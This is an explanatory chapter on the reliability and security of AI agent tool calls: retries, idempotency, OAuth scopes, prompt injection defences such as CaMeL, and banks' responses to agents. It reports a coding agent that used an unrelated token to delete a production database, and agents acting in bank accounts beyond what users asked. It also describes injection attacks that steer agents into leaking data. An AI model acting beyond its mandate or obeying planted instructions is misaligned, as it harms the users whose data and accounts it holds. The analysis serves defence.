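Even a correct change_booking call can go wrong after it leaves the harness. Suppose the harness sends the call for the 8:10 flight and gets no reply within 30 seconds. The airline may have moved the traveller and charged the $74, or it may have done nothing. A search without a reply is a much smaller problem, because the harness can send it again.

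### Reading, changing and undoing

Whether someone can reverse a change depends on the service's rules and on timing as much as on the tool. If the airline allows free cancellation for 24 hours, the traveller can easily undo a mistaken change_booking the next morning. But once another passenger has bought the Thursday seat, the traveller can't get it back. A temporary hold on a fare expires, so nobody has to undo it. The sender of an email loses control of it as soon as it reaches someone's inbox.

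Many of the tools available to AI agents are action tools, which modify something outside the agent. For *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers that appeared between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model classified 36.0% of them as action tools, 50.6% as tools for reading data, and 13.4% as tools for reasoning, such as calculators. Human checkers agreed with 81% of the model's classifications. Action tools' share of monthly downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months, ending above their 36.0% share of the tools collected.

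Download figures existed for only 3,854 of the servers, and they don't show which tools anyone called. Stein counted each download as one use of every tool on the server. If an airline's server had three tools for looking things up and one for changing a booking, each download would count as three uses for reading and one for action, even if customers only changed flights. Much of the growth came from tools that control a browser or a whole computer, which count as action tools even when an agent uses them just to read a page of fares.

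The census is therefore good evidence that developers increasingly install tools that can change things, mostly for software work, but it doesn't show what share of calls make changes. It also didn't measure reversibility, which Stein suggests for later research. Payments are the most worrying area of growth. The number of servers with tools that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, with a trend towards cryptocurrency, where payers have fewer ways to reverse a transaction.

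### A booking change with no reply

When a call to change_booking times out, the call may have been lost on its way to the airline, the airline's system may have crashed before making the change, or the airline may have made the change and its reply may have been lost. The harness receives the same error in all three cases.

Suppose 10,000 travellers ask for a change and 2% of the calls time out, half of them after the airline has made the change. Of the 200 bookings in doubt, 100 have changed and 100 have not. Two simple policies give these results:

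| After a timeout, the harness | Duplicate changes | Changes never made | Changes made but reported as failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always retries | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Never retries | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The table assumes that every retry gets a reply and that the airline treats it as a new request. If retries time out at the same rate and the harness keeps trying until it gets a reply, the expected number of duplicates rises slightly, to about 102. The second policy may also cause duplicates later, since a traveller told that the change failed may make it again on the airline's website.

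The effect of a duplicate call depends on how the tool works. If change_booking assigns the traveller to the 8:10 flight, a second call leaves them in the same seat. The call is idempotent for the seat, meaning that repeating it has no further effect, but the airline may still charge another $74. A tester who checked only the seats would give blind retrying a perfect score, even though 100 travellers had each paid $148.

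*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes three other faults that can leave a harness with incorrect information about the service's state. With delayed visibility, the airline has made the change but get_booking still returns Thursday's flight. With partial success, the airline moves the reservation but fails to issue a new ticket. In a stale conflict, someone else has changed the booking since the agent last read it, so a call that would have worked before the change now fails.

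### Why MCP leaves retries to the client

Until July 2026, an MCP server could number the messages in a response, so that a client that lost its connection could reconnect, give the number of the last message it had received and collect the rest. The protocol version dated 28 July removed this feature (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If a response stream breaks now, the request is lost, and the client has to send a new one with a new identifier.

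The same version dropped sessions so that any of a service's machines could answer any request. Replaying messages fits poorly with this design, because a machine has to store each message until the client returns for it, and the client has to reach that machine or one that shares its storage. Removing replay makes large services easier to run, but the client now has to work out what happened to a call whose reply was lost.

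Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires servers to treat a closed stream as a cancellation and recommends that they stop work as soon as practical. If the airline had already moved the traveller, stopping does not undo the change, and the server must not send any further messages about that request.

Under the July change, clients "must" re-issue a lost request. Taken literally, this would produce the 100 duplicate changes. It is more sensible to read the rule as specifying how to retry, which is by making a new request, and to let the harness decide whether retrying is safe. The retry has a new request identifier, so the server can't use that to recognise the repeat, and something else in the call has to link the two attempts. Once the client has a task identifier, the Tasks extension lets it keep asking for the outcome, but the reply that contains the identifier can also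 get lost.

### Making a retry safe

The most complete remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label for one intended change. The harness creates the key before its first attempt, saves it and includes it in the call:

```json
{"name": "change_booking",
 "arguments": {"booking": "K7Q2MX", "offer": "F81",
               "idempotency_key": "c81e-40f7-9b2d"}}
```

The airline looks up the key when the call arrives. If the key is new, the airline makes the change and records the key and the outcome together, so that a crash can't leave one saved without the other. If the key is already on record, the airline returns the earlier outcome and changes nothing. The harness can then retry all 200 calls, and every traveller gets one change and one charge.

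This works only if the airline's service supports the key. A service that ignores the key will make the change twice if the call is repeated. The airline also has to keep each key for longer than a client might wait before retrying, and to handle two copies of a call that arrive at the same moment.

The harness has to send the same key with every attempt. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues calculate the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a block of time. The harness can then recreate a key without having saved it, but a retry just after the block ends gets a different key, and so does an email that the model has reworded between attempts. A random key, saved before the first attempt, avoids both problems. No key can correct the call itself. If the model chose F95 instead of F81, the key prevents a second booking, but the airline still books the wrong flight.

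When a service doesn't accept keys, the harness can check whether the change went through before retrying. After a timeout, it calls get_booking. If the reservation shows Friday at 8:10, the harness records a success, and if it still shows Thursday, the harness tries again. With accurate reads, it would retry only the 100 calls that had failed. This requires the service to offer a way to read whatever the tool changes. Airlines usually offer this for bookings, but a text-message provider might have nothing to look up.

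A read can also come too early. The airline may answer it from a copy of the database that is a few seconds behind, or the original call may still be in a queue. In both cases, the harness still sees Thursday's flight and retries a change that has gone through or is about to. If this happened with one in ten of the 100 completed changes, reading back would still let 10 duplicates through. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues therefore let the check return "true", "false" or "unknown", and have the harness wait and check again when the answer is unknown. They also require the check to cover the whole intended outcome, because a reservation can exist without a valid ticket. Where a service supports both methods, the harness should read first and then retry with the original key.

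### Previewing a change and compensating for it

Some services divide a change into a preview and a commitment. The airline could hold offer F81 for 15 minutes and report the extra cost. The harness would check that this is within the traveller's $100 limit before sending a confirmation. Losing the reply to the hold does little harm, because the hold expires. But the reply to the confirmation can get lost too, so a preview mainly prevents wrong changes and is less effective against duplicate ones. The airline also has to guarantee the price until the confirmation arrives, or the preview may be out of date.

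MCP's July version makes previews easier to build, because a server can answer a call with a request for confirmation, and the client then repeats the call with the user's answer. In an endorsement that MCP published with the release, Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, welcomed this as a way to confirm a new project's cost or a query that would delete data.

Once a wrong or duplicate change has happened, the harness can only offset it with a new action, called a compensating action. It might cancel a second reservation or request a refund of the extra $74. The service has to offer such an action, and the harness needs the identifier of the original change, which may have been in the lost reply. The cancellation can also time out, so it needs its own key or check.

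Compensation often doesn't fully undo an action. Cancelling a non-refundable fare frees the seat but doesn't return the money, and moving the traveller back to Thursday requires an empty seat and perhaps another fee. After a mistaken email, the agent can only send a correction, which leaves the recipient with two messages. This is a good reason to put the action that is hardest to reverse last. The flight agent, for example, should confirm the new booking with the airline before it emails the itinerary.

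### Two tests with deliberate faults

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested agents on simulated scheduling, travel, customer support and shopping tasks while making some of their tool calls fail. It used 1,280 runs of Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both now old models. One part tested each type of fault separately, in 80 runs each. Agents completed 98.75% of tasks when the only faults were timeouts, 97.5% when some replies were incomplete, and 93.75% when the service refused calls because too many had arrived. Gupta concludes that these refusals do the most damage, and notes that agents sometimes gave up after one. But the best and worst results differ by only four runs, which could easily be chance.

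The timeout result is weak evidence about lost replies. According to the paper's pseudocode, a simulated timeout returned an error without running the tool. Nothing had changed in the service, so retrying was always right. Success in the travel test also depended on whether the final record showed a confirmed reservation for the right passenger, so a second charge could go undetected.

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues tested the harder case in August 2026, also in a simulation. One task was to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message, and the other was to update an invoice and create a matching record. They added a wrapper around the tools that checked the service after an unclear reply, retried at most once if the action had not happened, and used idempotency keys. Gemini Flash-Lite ran every task, with the same sequence of random faults with and without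 the wrapper. The chance of a timeout was 5%, 20% and 35% at the low, medium and high fault levels, and no other fault was more likely. At each fault level, each task ran 25 times with the wrapper and 25 times without it, for a total of 300 runs.

| Task and fault level | Runs with duplicates, blind retry | Runs with duplicates, wrapper | Success, blind retry | Success, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
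| Customer, low | 20% | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| Customer, medium | 44% | 16% | 84% | 100% |
| Customer, high | 72% | 20% | 64% | 100% |
| Invoice, low | 32% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Invoice, medium | 52% | 16% | 96% | 96% |
| Invoice, high | 76% | 20% | 96% | 100% |

The reductions are large and all in the same direction, but the comparison overstates the wrapper's benefit because the other agent was told to retry failed calls without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. Without those instructions, an agent might sometimes have checked on its own. The paper also describes the drop in duplicates as significant in every setting, but its p-values for the customer task are 0.0502 at the low level and 0.0622 at the medium level, both just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. With only 25 runs, an observed rate of 20% is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 39%.

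The wrapper achieved 100% success on the customer task at the high level, even though the task called for exactly one message and a fifth of the wrapper's runs contained duplicates. The paper's formula for success covers only the customer's status and activation time, which may explain the discrepancy.

In a separate run of the customer task at the medium level, the researchers compared three methods. Blind retrying succeeded about 58% of the time, checking and then retrying about 72%, and checking without retrying about 80%. Duplicates occurred in about 42%, 28% and 20% of runs, respectively. The researchers reasonably conclude that checking accounts for most of the benefit. It is less clear whether a harness can do without retries, because the simulated timeouts happened after the service had started or finished the work. In the flight example, half the timeouts leave the booking unchanged,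 so a harness that checked but never retried would correctly report 100 failures and leave those travellers on the Thursday flight.

### The closing message and the service's records

The flight agent's closing message is the model's summary of the text it has received, so errors or gaps in that text can make the message wrong. If the airline's reply was lost, the model may report a failure when the traveller is already booked on Friday's flight. If the airline replied only that it had accepted the request for processing, the model may report a completed change that never takes place. The model can also misreport a clear reply. A confident tone doesn't distinguish any of these errors from a correct report.

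Checking the service's final state avoids relying on the message. After the run, separate code calls get_booking again and compares the record with the request. For the flight, it would check the date, departure time, passengers, ticket and extra cost. τ-bench scores runs in much the same way, by comparing the final database with the expected one. The itinerary needs its own check, because a mail provider's confirmation may mean only that it has accepted the email for delivery.

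An agent can repeat an action and still leave the service in the correct final state. On the invoice task at the high fault level, blind retrying reached the right final state in 96% of runs but repeated a change in 76%. A tester needs the service's history of changes as well as its current record to find these repeats. In the flight example, the booking would look correct, and the second $74 charge would appear only in the airline's payment records and on the traveller's card statement.

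### The deletion of the PocketOS database

In April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings. PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, quoted in Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, said the agent was working on a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login credentials. It then took nine seconds to delete a storage volume containing live customer data at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

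Railway has confirmed the central facts, although it had an incentive to dispute Crane's criticism of its product. In the company's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to delete a volume through Railway's API, the interface that programs use. The command took effect immediately and had no undo, whereas a user who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to reverse it.

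The remedies for lost replies would not have helped, because Railway received one clear command and carried it out. A preview might have helped if it had shown that the volume held live data. Compensating for the deletion required a copy to restore from, but the same deletion had removed PocketOS's access to its backups. Crane said the latest copy he could recover was three months old. In a post quoted by Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, he wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything more.

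Railway eventually restored the data. It keeps separate off-site backups for disasters such as a data-centre failure, but customers could not restore from these themselves, so neither the agent nor PocketOS could undo the deletion. It would be unwise to count on a hosting company being able to reverse the next one.

On 1 May, Railway (2026) announced that volumes deleted through the API would also remain recoverable for 48 hours. According to Railway's documentation, one command that deletes individual files will not run at all when an AI agent invokes it. The delay is probably more dependable than the block, because it also protects against faulty scripts and human mistakes and doesn't require the service to identify the caller. However, someone still has to notice the deletion within 48 hours. A delay also suits stored data better than flights, since an airline could not afford to keep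 the old seat empty for 48 hours after every booking change.

When Crane later asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed instead of checking. Several reports called this a confession. It has the same weakness as a closing message, because the model may have answered with a plausible reason instead of the real one. The delete command that Railway received is much better evidence of what happened. The token that authorised the command came from a file unrelated to the agent's task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane said he had not known that it could also delete a volume.

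## Permission: what an agent may do and whose instructions it follows

Deleting the PocketOS database was within the token's scope (the actions and data that a credential technically permits) but outside the agent's mandate (what the requester authorised).

The flight agent has the same mismatch. The traveller's airline login lets the agent move the Thursday flight, but also lets it cancel the return leg, spend frequent-flyer miles and change the passport number on file, which nobody asked for. The mandate also depends on details that the login doesn't restrict, such as price. Moving the traveller to Friday morning is within the mandate at $74 extra and outside it at $120, but the airline's system would accept either change.

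An agent may exceed its mandate because the model made a mistake, because someone else's text steered it, or because it was trying to get past an obstacle, as the PocketOS agent apparently was. Narrower permissions limit the damage in every case, so they are useful even when nobody can predict the cause.

### Delegating access with a token

OAuth is a widely used standard for giving a program limited access to an account without giving it the password. If the airline supported it, the flight agent could get access like this:

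1. The company behind the agent registers it with the airline, which issues an identifier for it.
2. When the traveller connects the account, the harness sends the traveller's browser to the airline's own sign-in page. The web address includes the agent's identifier, the permissions it is requesting and a fingerprint of a random secret that the harness keeps.
3. The traveller signs in there, so only the airline receives the password. The airline then displays the permissions.
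4. If the traveller approves, the airline sends the browser back to the agent's site with a short-lived code that works once.
5. The harness sends the code and the secret to the airline. If the secret matches the fingerprint, the airline returns an access token. Someone who had intercepted the code alone could not use it.
6. The harness attaches the token to each call, and the airline checks the token's permissions and expiry time before acting.

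The airline's reply in step 5 might look like this:

```json
{"access_token": "(a long random string)",
 "token_type": "Bearer",
 "expires_in": 3600,
 "scope": "bookings.read bookings.change"}
```

This token lasts an hour. The airline may also issue a refresh token, which the harness can exchange for new access tokens until the traveller withdraws permission. The model doesn't need either token in its context, because the harness makes the calls.

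| | Password | OAuth token |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can do | Almost anything the traveller can do online | What the approved permissions cover |
| How the traveller ends access | Changes the password and signs out open sessions | Disconnects that agent |
| What the airline can record | A login by the traveller | A call by a particular agent for the traveller |

A token can still be much broader than the mandate. The permission "bookings.change" probably covers both legs of the trip, at any price. An extension to OAuth called Rich Authorization Requests allows a more detailed permission, which for this request could be:

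```json
{"type": "flight_change", "booking": "K7Q2MX", "leg": "outbound",
 "date": "2026-10-16", "depart_before": "12:00",
 "extra_usd_below": 100}
```

With this permission, the airline itself would refuse the $120 flight and any attempt to cancel the return leg. But the airline would have to build support for such permissions, and someone would have to convert the traveller's sentence into these fields correctly. If a model converted it and left out the price limit, the airline would enforce the permission without that limit.

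### Least privilege and excessive agency

In security engineering, least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, applies this principle to language models in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, which divides excessive agency into excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy.

| Excess | In the flight request | Remedy |
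|---|---|---|
| Functionality | The airline's tools include cancel_booking, which this request never needs | Remove the tool from the list |
| Permissions | search_flights uses a credential that can also change bookings | Use a read-only credential |
| Autonomy | change_booking runs without anyone confirming the charge | Require approval |

Removing cancel_booking from the model's tool list leaves the token able to cancel bookings, so a faulty tool or a program that stole the token could still cancel the trip. Narrowing the token can't block a call that the mandate forbids but the token has to allow, such as the $120 change. To catch such a call, the harness can compare the fares or ask the traveller.

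One of OWASP's examples is an assistant that summarises email. Its developer chose a mail plug-in that could also send messages, and an attacker's email caused the model to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it. A plug-in that could only read mail, a read-only token or a rule that the user must press "send" would each have prevented the theft, while limiting how fast the assistant could send messages would only have reduced it.

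The flight agent needs the opposite permission, to send mail but not read it, because it only has to send an itinerary. Many people would connect the whole mailbox because it takes one click, which would let strangers put text in front of the model by email.

OWASP also recommends that the external service, not the model, decide what is allowed and check every request. The service can apply a rule the same way every time, but it can apply only the rules it has. The airline has no rule about $100 unless somebody supplies one.

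### A narrow token or a logged-in browser

A flight-status plug-in can work with a token that lets it read only one kind of record, but a stand-alone agent that operates the traveller's logged-in browser has access to the entire account. The website identifies the browser by a session cookie, a small piece of data that it issues at login, and the cookie normally carries all the customer's powers. According to Biometric Update's *A world of powerful AI Agents needs new identity framework*, Peter Horadan, who runs Vouched, warned in August 2025 that typing an airline password into the browser window of ChatGPT's agent leaves the agent with a valid session at that airline. Vouched sells identity checks for agents, but his point is correct.

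Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, can use both kinds of access. It is a standing agent that also does single errands. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes how Muse opens a browser, fills in forms and uses stored credentials without the model receiving them. A separate "Sentinel" agent must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Muse can pay for some purchases with a single-use card number.

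Keeping a password out of the model's context prevents the model from revealing it but doesn't protect the account, because once the browser is logged in, the model can press "cancel trip" without the password. The single-use card number limits access more effectively, because it can't be used again if the shop leaks it. The Sentinel's usefulness depends on how often it catches bad actions, and Meta's announcement does not include that rate.

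Access to a mailbox needs particular care because other services use email to confirm who someone is. Anyone who can read a traveller's email can often request a new airline password and collect the reset link. Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) states that Muse ignores password-reset links and one-time codes in a connected mailbox, and that users can let it read email without letting it send any. Both limits are sensible. Without the one on reset links, even read-only access could give an agent a way into the user's other accounts.

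### The confused deputy

In 1988, the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write to a protected directory so that it could record usage statistics. The compiler also let users name a file for its debugging output. One user named the system's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler used its own permission and overwrote the billing records.

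Hardy called this a confused deputy, meaning a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority for them. The compiler never checked whose authority it was using to write to the file. In Hardy's remedy, a user who names a file must also supply the permission to write to it, so the compiler never uses its own permission on someone else's behalf.

Prompt injection can turn an agent into a confused deputy. The flight agent has the traveller's authority to change a booking and send email. If it reads a web page and follows an instruction that the page's author planted there, it uses the traveller's authority on that author's behalf. Checking the login can't reveal the problem, because every credential is valid and the airline receives a correctly formed call from an approved agent.

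Hardy's compiler could be repaired because its file names arrived in a known place. An agent's instructions and data arrive together.

### Why models mix up instructions and data

A model receives the request, the tool descriptions and the tools' replies as one sequence of tokens. ArnoldIT's *The Three LLM Factors that Invite Cyberattacks* (2025) quotes Willison's explanation that "Everything eventually gets glued together into a sequence of tokens". Markers label which parts came from the user and which from a tool, and developers train models to give the user's parts priority. But this priority is a learned tendency, like choosing the right tool, and unfamiliar wording can defeat it.

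Databases once had a similar weakness, because programs built commands by pasting in whatever a customer had typed. Programmers fixed it by sending the command and the customer's text separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command. A standard language model has no equivalent way to separate instructions from other text.

More training makes injection harder, but another difficulty is that an agent often should act on text from a tool. If the airline's reply is "This offer has expired, search again", the agent should search again, but it should not comply if the reply is an instruction to email the traveller's passport number to a stranger. Both replies contain instructions, so to tell them apart the model has to work out what the traveller would want and who probably wrote the text.

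### Private data, untrusted content and outward communication

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The attacker puts instructions in the untrusted content, and the model follows them by reading the private data and sending it to the attacker.

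The flight agent can acquire all three through small additions:

| Tools in the run | Private data | Untrusted content | Outward communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| get_booking, search_flights | Yes | Little, if the airline controls the text | No |
| The same plus send_email | Yes | Little | Yes |
| The same plus a tool that reads the inbox | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The tool that completes the combination can only read data. A reviewer who saw it alone would probably call it the safest of the tools added, but adding it makes send_email more dangerous, even though send_email hasn't changed.

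MCP makes such combinations easy to create, because users connect servers from several companies and no single company is responsible for the whole set. A March 2026 Model Context Protocol post attributes the risk to the whole session rather than to any one server. It cites a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious calendar entry, a calendar server and a tool that ran code on the user's machine. Most of the damage came through the code tool, which would have been just as dangerous if the product's developer had built it in.

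Removing one capability is enough to block this route. The flight agent could keep send_email if the harness set the recipient to the traveller's address and the model wrote only the body. An attacker might then spoil the itinerary but could not have it emailed to anyone else. The developer also has to check for less obvious ways to send data out, since even requesting a web page sends some text to the page's owner.

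Willison's rule is about stolen data, but an attacker can do harm without stealing any. A planted instruction could cancel the return leg if the agent reads untrusted content and has change_booking, even with no outward channel. Tim Kellogg's scheme, which Willison (2025) recommended that November, covers this case. Kellogg labels a tool red if it exposes the agent to untrusted instructions and blue if it takes an action nobody would want an attacker to trigger. The agent then avoids mixing red and blue tools. Kellogg used a language model to label about 200 tools, so some labels may be wrong.

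For the flight request, a web browser would be red and change_booking blue. Once the agent had read an outside page, the harness could block change_booking for the rest of the run or require the traveller's approval for it. Either rule would get in the way of a task that needs both kinds of tool, such as reading a hotel's cancellation terms on its website and then cancelling the room.

MCP already lets a server label its tools as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat or in contact with outside parties. Clients should treat an unlabelled tool as destructive and in contact with outside parties. Model Context Protocol acknowledges that a dishonest server can mark a tool as read-only and use it to delete files, and that no label makes a model resist a planted instruction. The labels help a client decide when to ask the user, but a guarantee requires something the server can't misstate, such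 as a network rule that blocks outgoing traffic.

### Separating plans from untrusted text

Several designs limit the harm that can follow if the model obeys a planted instruction. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a 2025 paper, collects some of them. Its guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger actions with serious consequences.

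In the simplest version, the model writes its whole plan before it reads anything from outside. For the flight request, a planted instruction in the search results then could not add a step that cancels the return leg. It might still change the contents of a planned step, for example by getting the model to put a different address in the email.

Willison had earlier proposed using two models so that an instruction planted in a web page reaches only the one that can't act on it. The first model can call tools but never receives untrusted text. The second reads that text without access to any tools, and its output goes into a numbered variable that the first model can refer to without seeing the contents.

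CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, builds on this by tracking where each piece of data came from. One model turns the user's request into a short program, roughly like this:

```
booking = get_booking()
offers  = search_flights(booking.route, day_after(booking.date),
                         before="12:00")
best    = cheapest(offers)
if best.fare - booking.fare < 100:
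    new = change_booking(booking.id, best.offer)
    send_email(to=traveller.address, body=new.itinerary)
```

Ordinary software, not a model, runs the program line by line. When the program needs a value from unstructured text, a second model, which has no tools, extracts it. Each value carries a record of its source and of who may receive it, and anything calculated from that value inherits the record. Before each tool call, the software checks these records against a policy.

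Suppose the policy allows a booking's details to go only to the traveller and people the traveller has named. In the program above, the address comes from the traveller's account, so the software sends the email. If the address had come from a web page, the software would block the call, however convincing the page was. This resembles Hardy's remedy, since a value from a web page carries none of the traveller's authority.

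An agent that follows a program written in advance completes fewer tasks. This design works well for the flight request, whose steps are predictable, but badly for "Do whatever the airline's email asks", because the right steps are in the untrusted text. The planning model can't look at an unexpected reply and improvise, and that ability is the main reason for using an agent. A developer might sensibly use a fixed plan for payments and bookings and a freer agent for research that changes nothing.

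These designs also fail to prevent several kinds of harm. A false fare in the airline's data would still lead the program to choose the wrong flight, because it is supposed to act on fares. A planted sentence could still end up in a summary and mislead the reader. Someone has to write the policies, and users will learn to approve everything if a policy stops too many harmless calls. The designs don't help if the traveller's request was ambiguous or if the model wrote a program that didn't match it.

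### How large the threat is

Practitioners put prompt injection first in OWASP's August 2026 list of risks for language-model applications, as they had in the previous two editions. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, a ranking by recorded incidents alone would have left prompt injection out of the top ten.

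OWASP attributes the difference to security teams' efforts to stop injection, which keep successful attacks out of public databases. That is plausible, but a low count could also mean that attackers have had easier methods or that victims did not recognise the attacks. The ranking measures what practitioners worry about, not how likely a particular agent is to follow a planted instruction.

A measured success rate can make an agent look safer than it is, because an attacker needs only one success. The relevant figure is the attacker's pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. If an agent resists 99.5% of planted instructions, an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers can also study a defence and change their wording, so a test with a fixed set of attacks tends to overstate the agent's safety. This arithmetic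 supports OWASP's advice, reported by Infosecurity Magazine, to assume that the model's defences will eventually fail and to restrict what the model can do once they have.

### A disclosure without an attacker

An employee told Shane Mac, a start-up chief executive in Nashville, that his personal finances were in a company Slack channel. The post showed his checking and savings balances, the costs of a house project and recurring charges such as car insurance, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story carried by Mint.

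Mac used Grok Bot, an always-on agent from SpaceXAI, rather than a single-task agent. He had given one agent, "Personal CFO", read-only access to his bank accounts and linked another, "Chief of Staff", to his work Slack, believing this kept the two apart. By his account, the agent confused chat groups with similar names and "handled an ambiguous instruction badly". He said the Grok Bot team told him they had fixed the problem.

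The agent had permission to read the bank balances and some way of posting to Slack, and it sent the data to the wrong audience. Nobody had planted an instruction. Its read-only access to the bank prevented it from moving money but did not limit where it could send what it read.

Giving two agents different names and jobs doesn't create a boundary unless the software also prevents data from passing between them. A record of who may read each piece of data, like the one in CaMeL, could have stopped the post, because the software would have blocked a balance marked for Mac alone from going to a company channel. It would have been simpler to give the finance agent no way to send data to Slack. The same mistake can happen in a single run. If the traveller has two contacts named Sam, an agent told to "email Sam the itinerary" could send the traveller's home address and booking reference to a colleague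 by mistake.

### How a service recognises an agent

With an OAuth token, the airline can tell which company's product is calling and for which customer, but not necessarily which run made the call or what the traveller asked for. Soria Parra and Delimarsky acknowledged in August that MCP's authorisation assumes a person will approve access in a browser. This suits a traveller at a laptop better than an agent that runs on a server overnight, acts for someone who isn't there or passes part of a job to another agent that should have less access.

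Agent identity has become a priority for the protocol, and part of that work is a standard called Demonstrating Proof of Possession. An ordinary bearer token works for anyone who has a copy. With proof of possession, the harness also signs each request with a private key, so a stolen token is useless without the key. This protects against token theft but not against prompt injection, because the harness still signs the calls a misled agent makes.

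Many agents don't use tokens. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra’s Poppy Lets Customers Set Limits for AI Agents* reports Sierra's observation that agents often sign in as the customer and click through pages built for people. The business has no standard way to know that an agent is present or what the customer approved. PYMNTS's own research found that only 23% of merchants could clearly identify traffic from AI.

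Meta and Sierra responded in October 2026 with the Personal Agent Protocol, or Poppy. An agent identifies itself to the business and can begin as a guest, which is enough to ask about a returns policy. For anything that requires an account, the customer can sign in on the company's own page and choose read-only or write access. The sessions use OAuth. The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol* lists limits on specific actions as a possible later addition. In the protocol's initial form, the airline could therefore learn that an agent was calling and was allowed to make changes, but not that it was allowed to move only one flight for less than $100.

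United did not wait for a standard before announcing, on 11 November, that it would bar unauthorised personal agents from booking flights. In a statement carried in CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*, the airline warned that shared credentials could lead to unintended purchases, account changes or use of miles, and that an agent checking in for a passenger might break federal rules on declaring what is in the luggage. Henry Harteveldt, an airline analyst, also saw a commercial motive, because United wants to deal with its customers directly and automated searches cost it money.

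Small (2026), in *United Is Banning AI Agents From Booking Flights*, reports that agents may browse United's site but not complete a purchase. The flight agent could therefore still compare fares there, but the traveller would presumably have to make the change personally. Small adds that Delta and American have signalled that agents can book in some circumstances. But National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* counts Delta among the companies that have shut agents out, so Delta's position is unclear.

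### Agents in bank accounts

In October 2026, Axios reported that large US banks had found unapproved AI agents operating in customers' accounts. Most had access because customers had given them a username and password. Madison Mills, the Axios reporter, told CBS News in *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* that some agents also appeared to have done things the customer had not authorised, such as calling a bank with a complaint. She said they were not hacking or draining accounts. Morgan Stanley said it had observed no such activity on its platforms.

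JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Charles Schwab already block outside agents from logging in or moving money, while Wells Fargo permits them at the customer's own risk. Schwab stops very few attempts by unauthorised agents to move client money for a brokerage of its size. Its chief executive put the number at 10 to 20 a week.

The banks argue that an agent with a customer's password is a security risk because it looks exactly like the customer. National Law Review explains that such an agent has all the customer's permissions, no limits of its own and no separate record of its actions. It also undermines multi-factor authentication, the extra check meant to confirm that a person is logging in. If $5,000 leaves an account at three in the morning, the bank can't tell whether the customer asked for it, the agent misunderstood or a criminal has the password. A senior bank official made much the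 same complaint to Axios, according to Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026).

The banks also have money at stake. An agent could move a household's idle cash from a checking account that pays about 0.1% to one that pays 3.3% or more, which a customer might regard as the best reason to have an agent. National Law Review cites an estimate that such transfers could cost banks $47 billion a year.

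David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, argued for user-directed access. He said the activity Axios described came mostly from agents that customers had authorised, not rogue ones. He wrote that sharing a password may break a bank's terms but isn't a cyberattack. In a fuller quotation in The Blaze (2026), he cited American Express as a model because its connection to Muse lets users grant, limit and revoke access. He called read-only access a sensible interim step, but said full write access with a customer's credentials was "a different risk category".

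FDATA, a trade group for companies that use customers' financial data, would go further. Its white paper, as described in The Paypers' *FDATA white paper outlines agentic fintech governance*, divides what agents do into reading, instructing and transacting, and applies existing financial rules to each. It recommends letting customers give standing permission for transactions within set limits, and setting clearer rules on who pays when something goes wrong. FDATA's members would gain from wider access, just as the banks gain from restricting it.

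The banks are right about passwords, and Sacks largely concedes this. But their security argument doesn't justify refusing every form of write access. A bank could issue a token that lets an agent pay one electricity company up to $200 a month, and record each payment as the agent's. The customer would get the service, with the limits and audit trail the bank says are missing. This would take time to build, and a bank that stands to lose deposits has little reason to build it quickly.

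Regulation might settle some questions about what an agent may do with a customer's bank account. In October 2024, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule requiring banks to share account data, free of charge, with third parties that a customer had authorised. Banking groups sued, a federal court blocked enforcement, and the first deadline passed in April 2026 without effect. The bureau sent a revised proposal for White House review that August. Open questions include whether banks may charge for access and who counts as a customer's authorised representative. The original rule covered access to data, so even if the bureau accepted agents as representatives, they would not automatically gain the right to move money.

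## Human approval, records and responsibility

A bank that lets an agent pay one electricity company up to $200 a month limits the damage from a mistake, but somebody still has to notice when the bill is wrong. People can oversee an agent by approving or refusing an action beforehand, watching and interrupting the agent during a run, or using records afterwards to work out what happened and who should pay.

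The best time for a person to check an agent's work depends mostly on whether the action can be undone. A person can correct a report after the run, but has to decide whether to approve a non-refundable fare or an email before the agent makes the tool call.

### What makes an approval useful

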